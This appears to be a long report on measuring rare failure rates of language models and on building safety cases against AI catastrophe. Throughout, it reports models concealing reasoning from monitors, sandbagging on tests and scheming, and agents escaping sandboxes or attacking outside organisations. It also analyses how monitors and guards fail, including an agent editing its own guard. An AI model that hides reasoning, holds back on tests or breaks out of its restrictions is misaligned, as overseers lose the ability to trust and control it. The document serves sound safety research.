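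The larger errors came from the longer functions. The table shows five of those 12 rates. The last column is the share of the real model's failures whose exact code also appeared among the altered model's failures.

| Rate by direct count | Straight line, as a multiple of the count | Importance sampling, as a multiple of the count | Failures also found by the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
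| 1.0 × 10^-4 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8.0 × 10^-5 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 3.9 × 10^-3 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 1.9 × 10^-4 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an answer 77 times too low, because the altered model almost never wrote the insecure code that the real model wrote. In the second, one rare failure with a very large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. The straight line did much better in those rows but was eight times too low in the third and five times too high in the fourth. A tester could not have known which method to trust, because the last column requires the direct count that the methods are meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates would be a warning, but in the third row both are far too low.

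### Moving towards a failure in stages

Other researchers avoid training or steering a copy. Dorman and colleagues use tilted sampling, which favours replies with an extreme value of some score φ. They sample replies with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(−λ × φ(x)),

where λ sets the strength of the tilt. Their program starts with one reply, cuts it off at some point, and lets the original model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours extreme scores. Combining the results for several values of λ gives the probability of each score. They demonstrated the method on a small model that writes children's stories, by asking how often it would write something very hard to read.

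Yang and colleagues tried tilted sampling on their word events, with somewhat more computing than their own method used. The sampling was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5. They think the sampler's small edits seldom lead from an ordinary reply to an isolated group of failures.

Adaptive splitting divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a sample that reaches each of nine stages has a one in ten chance of passing it, the probability of passing all nine is 10^-9, and a tester can estimate each stage's probability with a modest sample. Parulekar and Liu apply this to Wu and Hilton's problem, using activations instead of text. At each stage, their method discards the activations that are furthest from producing the target token, copies the others, and makes small random changes to the copies while keeping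 them typical of the model. The estimate depends on how accurately they have described typical activations.

Parulekar and Liu tested only models with one, two and four layers, on events with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-5. Splitting had less bias than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods about tied on the two-layer model. But recombination could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, because it mostly overestimated. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure.

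The weighted ensemble method does something similar while the model is writing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies to one prompt and pause them at intervals. At each pause they use the model's internal activations to group the unfinished replies, then copy some replies in groups with few and drop some from groups with many. Each reply has a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged.

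Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two seem likely to fail. The method might turn those two into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each, and reduce the other 98 to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the 50 copies fail, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002. All the text comes from the original model, so a tester can reuse the replies if the definition of a failure changes later. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped. Poor grouping makes the method less efficient, though, and the estimate is zero if no reply fails.

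### From one prompt to many

Except for the work that follows Wu and Hilton, these methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt or small set of prompts. That rate can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each while keeping the meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 9.3 × 10^-7. For one rewording, the estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. If one prompt in 190 million were as risky as that rewording, the model's average failure rate would exceed 10^-9.

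A test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include a prompt that turns up once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues use the worst prompts in a small set to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a large set will be. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for, then take the ten highest and convert each to a score of −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line and extend it to larger sets.

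In a simple example, the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure with probability 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^-4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore cause a failure about 1.7 per cent of the time, and the worst of a billion about 45 per cent.

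Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the real value. In a broader comparison of forecasts for the worst prompt, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time.

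This is close to what reliability growth models do, since both fit a line to measurable failures and extend it to a region without data. The choice of curve can matter as much for this method as for those models. Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts and used it to forecast how many prompts would be especially dangerous. Its forecasts were off by three to four orders of magnitude on average, compared with about 0.8 for the line through the ten worst scores.

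Jones and colleagues checked their extrapolation against sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, which the engineers who extended growth curves down to one failure in 10^14 inputs could not do. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

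Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, and it matched the results on prompts they had held back. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30 per cent for the test and the rest for the check. Nearly all the held-back prompts were therefore new wordings of requests already in the test, and there were only about 2.3 times as many held-back prompts as test prompts.

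### Which failures the estimates cover

The rarest rates that anyone has checked belong to the simplest events.

| Work | Events checked | Models | Rarest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | Five open models | About 10^-4 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | Qwen3-8B | A few in 100,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen words, a profanity score | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | About 10^-9 |
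| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen next token | Models of one to four layers | About 10^-9 |

All of these estimates require the tester to define the failure first, as the function h(x). The steered copies, the stand-in score and the reversed safety training also depend on knowing something about how the failure comes about. A direct test with a broad judge has an advantage because its upper limit covers every failure the judge can recognise, including kinds the testers didn't think of. Suppose a developer estimates the known ways of failing at 10^-9 and also runs 3 million ordinary rollouts without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the ways of failing that the altered copy missed could still add up to 10^-6, so the evidence supports a total rate of roughly 10^-6.

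The judge also has to be very accurate. Even an altered copy writes mostly ordinary replies, which have weights close to 1. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a test of 1,000, the mistake adds about 1/1,000 to the estimate, which is a thousand times the true rate in the example of a model that fails once in a million replies. A judge that misses failures makes the estimate too low, and Angell and colleagues warn that a strongly misaligned system could cause harm in ways that a judge does not detect.

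Only people with enough access to the model can do this work. Steering and training a copy require the model's weights, the weighted ensemble uses its internal activations, and Reichherzer and colleagues need the full token probabilities of both versions of the model. Developers have all of this for their own systems, but outside evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies do not.

None of the checks in the table involved an agent working through a long task. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to a conversation. The original model and the altered copy talk to the same user, so the probabilities of the user's replies cancel out of the weight. The same should be true of websites and software tools, so a tester would need to simulate them realistically but would not need to know the probability of each response.

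Long runs make this difficult, because an average difference of 0.1 per cent per token changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens would limit the weights, but it would help only with failures that depend on how the run begins. An agent altered to fail in one run out of ten would also cause about 100 real failures in 1,000 runs if the test environment were not properly sealed.

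## What would support a claim that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely?

The AI failure rates that researchers have checked so far are for events such as a model producing a chosen word or an insecure line of code. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone kill thousands of people or escaping human control. Developers still make claims about such events. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small".

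To support that claim for a particular model, a developer needs an argument as well as test results. In other industries, this argument takes the form of a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). An AI developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm or that safeguards would stop it, though some researchers want proof as well.

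### A model too weak to cause the harm

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps of an inability argument.

1. A red team, which is a group that plays the attacker, lists ways in which users or the AI itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after extra training to do them, for example on demonstrations by people.
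4. That training reliably brings out the abilities the model has.
5. The model remains unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or its developers modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the AI are.

The probability that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe does not fall as the model is used more, just as the probability that a program is fault-free does not fall with use. Inability can also be tested more efficiently, because testers try to make the model succeed at dangerous tasks instead of waiting for a rare event in ordinary use.

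When a model fails a test, the result only puts an upper limit on its ability. If a model attempts a proxy task 100 times without success, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is 3 per cent. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts, and could tell when one had worked, might still succeed up to 30 times. This limit also holds only if the model was trying, and a model that recognises a test might hold back. The extra training in step 3 makes holding back harder, but step 4 needs separate evidence.

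Step 5 eventually stops being true. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) gives a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two main claims are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Less than two years later, models from several developers had attacked outside organisations (Hindustan Times, *Making AI safer is not impossible*, 2026). Those developers would find it hard to defend the first claim.

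The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. It planned research on safety cases for more advanced models. The policies described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically call for developers to repeat capability tests during training, before release and afterwards. Retesting can show that an argument based on a model's inability no longer holds, but by then the model may already be in use.

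### When safeguards fail together

A developer whose model could cause the harm has to argue that something would prevent it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. As more people gain access to the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend, and on controls in the surrounding system.

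Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful attempt in 100. As with several programs for one task, multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer, one in a million, only if the safeguards fail independently. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the only guaranteed limit is that of the best single safeguard, one in 100. The exact probability is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed).

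To estimate the second factor, testers need cases in which the first safeguard has failed. They need about 300 such cases without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the second safeguard misses fewer than one in 100. Developers hope that genuine cases are very rare, so they have to stage them, and staged cases may be easier to catch.

A monitor and a model's alignment can easily fail together, because a misaligned model may hide the reasoning that the monitor checks. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of unsafe behaviour in a model's actions and written reasoning, and they catch a model more easily if it writes down its intention to cheat. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, unnamed sources told Axios that some advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations.

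A hypothetical model takes a harmful action in one task in 1,000, and its monitor misses one in 100 of the harmful actions that testers stage. If the monitor misses real harmful actions at the same rate, one goes undetected in every 100,000 tasks. But if the training that taught the model to misbehave also taught it to write misleading reasoning, the monitor might miss half of the real cases. The rate would then be one in 2,000, or 50 times higher.

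OpenAI's guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their sandboxes. This exposes gaps that current models can exploit, but a stronger model may find others.

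In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, a telecoms engineer said that separate AI systems should generate code and the guardrails around it, much as developers should not test their own work. This would remove one shared cause of failure, but both systems could still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately.

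### A simple guard beside the model

An engineer in the same study advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". Littlewood and Rushby's bound offers a way to calculate how much boxing in the AI reduces the risk of failure. The probability of a system failure is at most the probability that the complex part fails multiplied by the probability that the simple part has a relevant fault.

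Suppose the complex part is an AI agent, and the simple part is a program that blocks every command outside a short approved list. If tests suggest that the agent tries a forbidden command in fewer than one run in 1,000, and the assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the blocking program has a fault, the average risk that a forbidden command gets through is at most one in 100,000 per run.

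The bound covers an agent that searches for a fault in the guard and exploits it, because the bound already assumes that a faulty guard fails every time the agent misbehaves. But other assumptions behind it can fail.

- The agent may behave better in tests than in service. If the assessor cannot trust the one in 1,000, the only safe value is 1, and the limit becomes the 1 per cent chance that the guard has a fault.
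- The agent may be able to change the guard. The multiplication is valid because the guard either has a fault or does not, whatever the agent is doing. An agent that can edit the guard's code or settings could create the fault.
- The guard may not be as simple as it looks. Anthropic's models reached real organisations in 2026 because of a configuration error. OpenAI paused training after an agent slipped through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

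These incidents make it hard to justify a doubt as low as 1 per cent about a large sandbox. That figure is easier to justify for a small device that can only cut a cable, but such a device protects only against harms that need the cable. Neither could detect whether a model's answer to a chemist will help someone make a weapon. The Littlewood and Rushby bound could therefore apply to a simple guard against a specific, easily recognised action, but not to catastrophe in general.

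Safety engineers who have worked on conventional systems also favour focusing on the system around the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the conventional approach requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object to the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they call the opposite of what is needed.

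### Proof inside a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something much stronger than a guard for a few actions: proving that what the AI does will be safe, even if the AI itself has to remain a black box. This approach requires three components.

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
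- A **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks the AI or its output against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

In medical research, for example, an AI might propose a new molecule. The specification would set a limit on how harmful the molecule may be, the world model would describe its effects on the body, and the verifier would try to show that the harm stays within the limit.

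Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give such a guarantee. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare today's AI with nineteenth-century bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

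As an example of what testing can show, they say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Under the constant-rate formula, that conclusion has only 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

How hard the world model is to build depends on the AI's task. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller, because they know the physics and can limit the conditions of use. An AI that advises people or affects an economy would need a model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems write such models as readable programs, or learning a range of possible models from data. Where people are too hard to predict, the world model could include a set of possible responses, and the verifier would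 have to show that the AI is safe under every one. As the set widened, fewer useful actions would pass, because someone could misuse almost anything.

The specification is also hard to write. A rule that a robot must not hit anyone is fairly easy to formalise, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a way to predict what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider instead requiring that the AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

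They expect critics to say that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that the calculation can include uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a system that acts once an hour for a year, n is 8,760. If ε is one in a million, the plan is guaranteed to be safe for the year with probability at least 99.1 per cent. To guarantee that the chance of a violation in the year is below one in a million, ε would have to be about 10^-10 per step.

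That figure brings back the original problem, because someone must now show that the world model is almost never wrong. One advantage is that developers could reuse the same world model and verifier with each new version of the AI, so evidence about them would not become outdated every two months. But a stronger AI's actions may lead to situations the world model has never covered.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply does not cover accidents. In one of the 2026 attacks, according to Hindustan Times, the model wrongly treated its situation as a simulation, so its inaccurate picture of the world led to the harm. The last reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model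 at least makes them explicit.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) agrees that assurance needs an accurate model of the world. But in driverless cars and many other AI applications, machine learning builds that model from sensor data, and from the conventional engineering perspective nobody can assure its accuracy. Anthropic wrote in its sketches of possible safety cases that it is "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. Researchers are still working on world models that can be assured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model together with a formal version that software can check. It cites early work with measurable errors but presents the full proposal as a vision for future research.

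### Confidence in the whole argument

Any of these arguments could be wrong at some step. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this uncertainty for the cyber template. They found that to be 95 per cent sure of a fragment with seven components, all of which had to be right, an assessor must be 99.3 per cent sure of each component.

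They calculated this both by multiplying the seven confidences, which assumes that the components are independent, and by adding the seven doubts, which gives an upper bound on the total doubt even if the components are dependent. When the doubts are this small, the two methods give nearly the same answer. The second method also gives the requirements for larger arguments.

| Components that must all be right | Needed in each for 95% overall | Needed in each for 99.9% overall |
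|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.986% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 200 | 99.975% | 99.9995% |

Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach even 99.3 per cent confidence in components that involve judgements about the future. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the much higher confidence needed for catastrophic harms. Several arguments for the same claim might help, but only to the extent that their flaws differ.

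A weaker claim can be easier to support. A developer might claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all, or only that the probability of damage above a certain amount is below a stated limit. In both cases, the assessor's confidence is separate from the claim. Suppose a safety case concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the case is sound. If an unsound case would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is about

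0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10^-4,

or 500 times the claimed limit. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would hardly change this.

To make the confidence figures reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting estimates from a panel. Others can rerun and inspect this process, unlike a human expert's private judgement. But the models may all make the same mistake every time, so reproducible figures are not necessarily accurate. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that outsiders look for flaws in each safety case. They found that trying to put numbers on confidence can improve a case even when the numbers are hard to defend.

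### Safety cases as developers write them

Most published safety cases for advanced AI are sketches or templates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) illustrates an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, but does not claim that such a case would be sound or sufficient, even for near-future models. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, by researchers at Apollo Research and other organisations, sketches a case that a model would not cause a catastrophe by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper says the sketch lacks crucial details that a strong case would need.

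Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law, think that this work borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and update it until the system is retired. The AI versions are mostly written after a model is finished, to show that its developer cannot find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, Feakins and colleagues write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision already made. They also criticise the cyber template for citing evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

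Joshua Clymer, who helped develop safety cases for AI, thinks that writing one makes researchers think more clearly. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he gives the example of a problem too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur when the system is in use. The article also warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want.

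In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

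Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI would also keep records of what its agents do, give auditors access and publish its findings after serious incidents.

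These rules address motivated reasoning more directly than the earlier templates, and they start during training, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. But like aviation's process standards, they do not produce a failure rate, and AI developers have nothing like aviation's decades of safe flying to support their process. The guidelines also leave out deployment. Mowshowitz thinks that following all of them would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that they rely on listing the risks, since a list can be incomplete.

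OpenAI's November report covers deployment. The company requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the model's public release. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and says the Hugging Face attack showed why sandboxes are not enough on their own. It also says its stricter requirements have slowed releases. The report does not estimate the probability that all these safeguards fail.

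The evidence also includes how carefully people follow such procedures. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. An assessor who believes him should be less confident that a documented check took place as described.

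### Limits on the probability of catastrophe

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of the researchers who proposed guaranteed safe AI, has nevertheless called on companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent AI. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that he calls this probability the "Compton constant". He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

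The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project to build the first atomic bomb, where scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton probably decided that a three-in-a-million chance was acceptable. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later said there had been no such probability because ignition was impossible. His claim resembles an inability argument. An assessor could accept his physics and still allow a small chance of an error in it.

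Other industries set numerical limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the American figures for a nuclear reactor as one in 10,000 a year for core damage and one in 100,000 a year for a large release of radioactive material. Reactor engineers, like aircraft engineers, can work partly from the failure records of components, but no such record exists for the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe.

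Current estimates of the risk are far above these limits and vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, 10 to 20 per cent for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99 per cent for the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls every such figure a wild guess and thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. These people also mean different things by catastrophe, from human extinction to the collapse of civilisation. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above one in ten. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says almost nobody would accept such a risk from an aircraft, a drug or a reactor.

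The main objection to a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe is that no developer could show that a system meets it. Demonstrating a limit of one in a million per year with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 million catastrophe-free years, and there is only one world to observe. A few safe years would not settle a disagreement about whether the risk is that low, just as no practical test can settle a disagreement about ultra-high reliability.

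A calculated probability of catastrophe would also have to include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If a wrong argument would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a developer could meet Compton's limit only if the chance of the argument being wrong were at most three in 10,000. Rushby thought that roughly this much doubt was reasonable for a machine-checked proof about a small, simple program with correct requirements.

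At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI organisations promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Developers have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, because testing abilities is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Once a model crosses such a threshold, an inability argument no longer holds, but developers still have to decide how much risk to accept. Publishing a probability would let outsiders dispute the assumptions behind that decision. But agreement between several companies would add little if they all relied on the same tests and the same untested beliefs about how their models behave in use.
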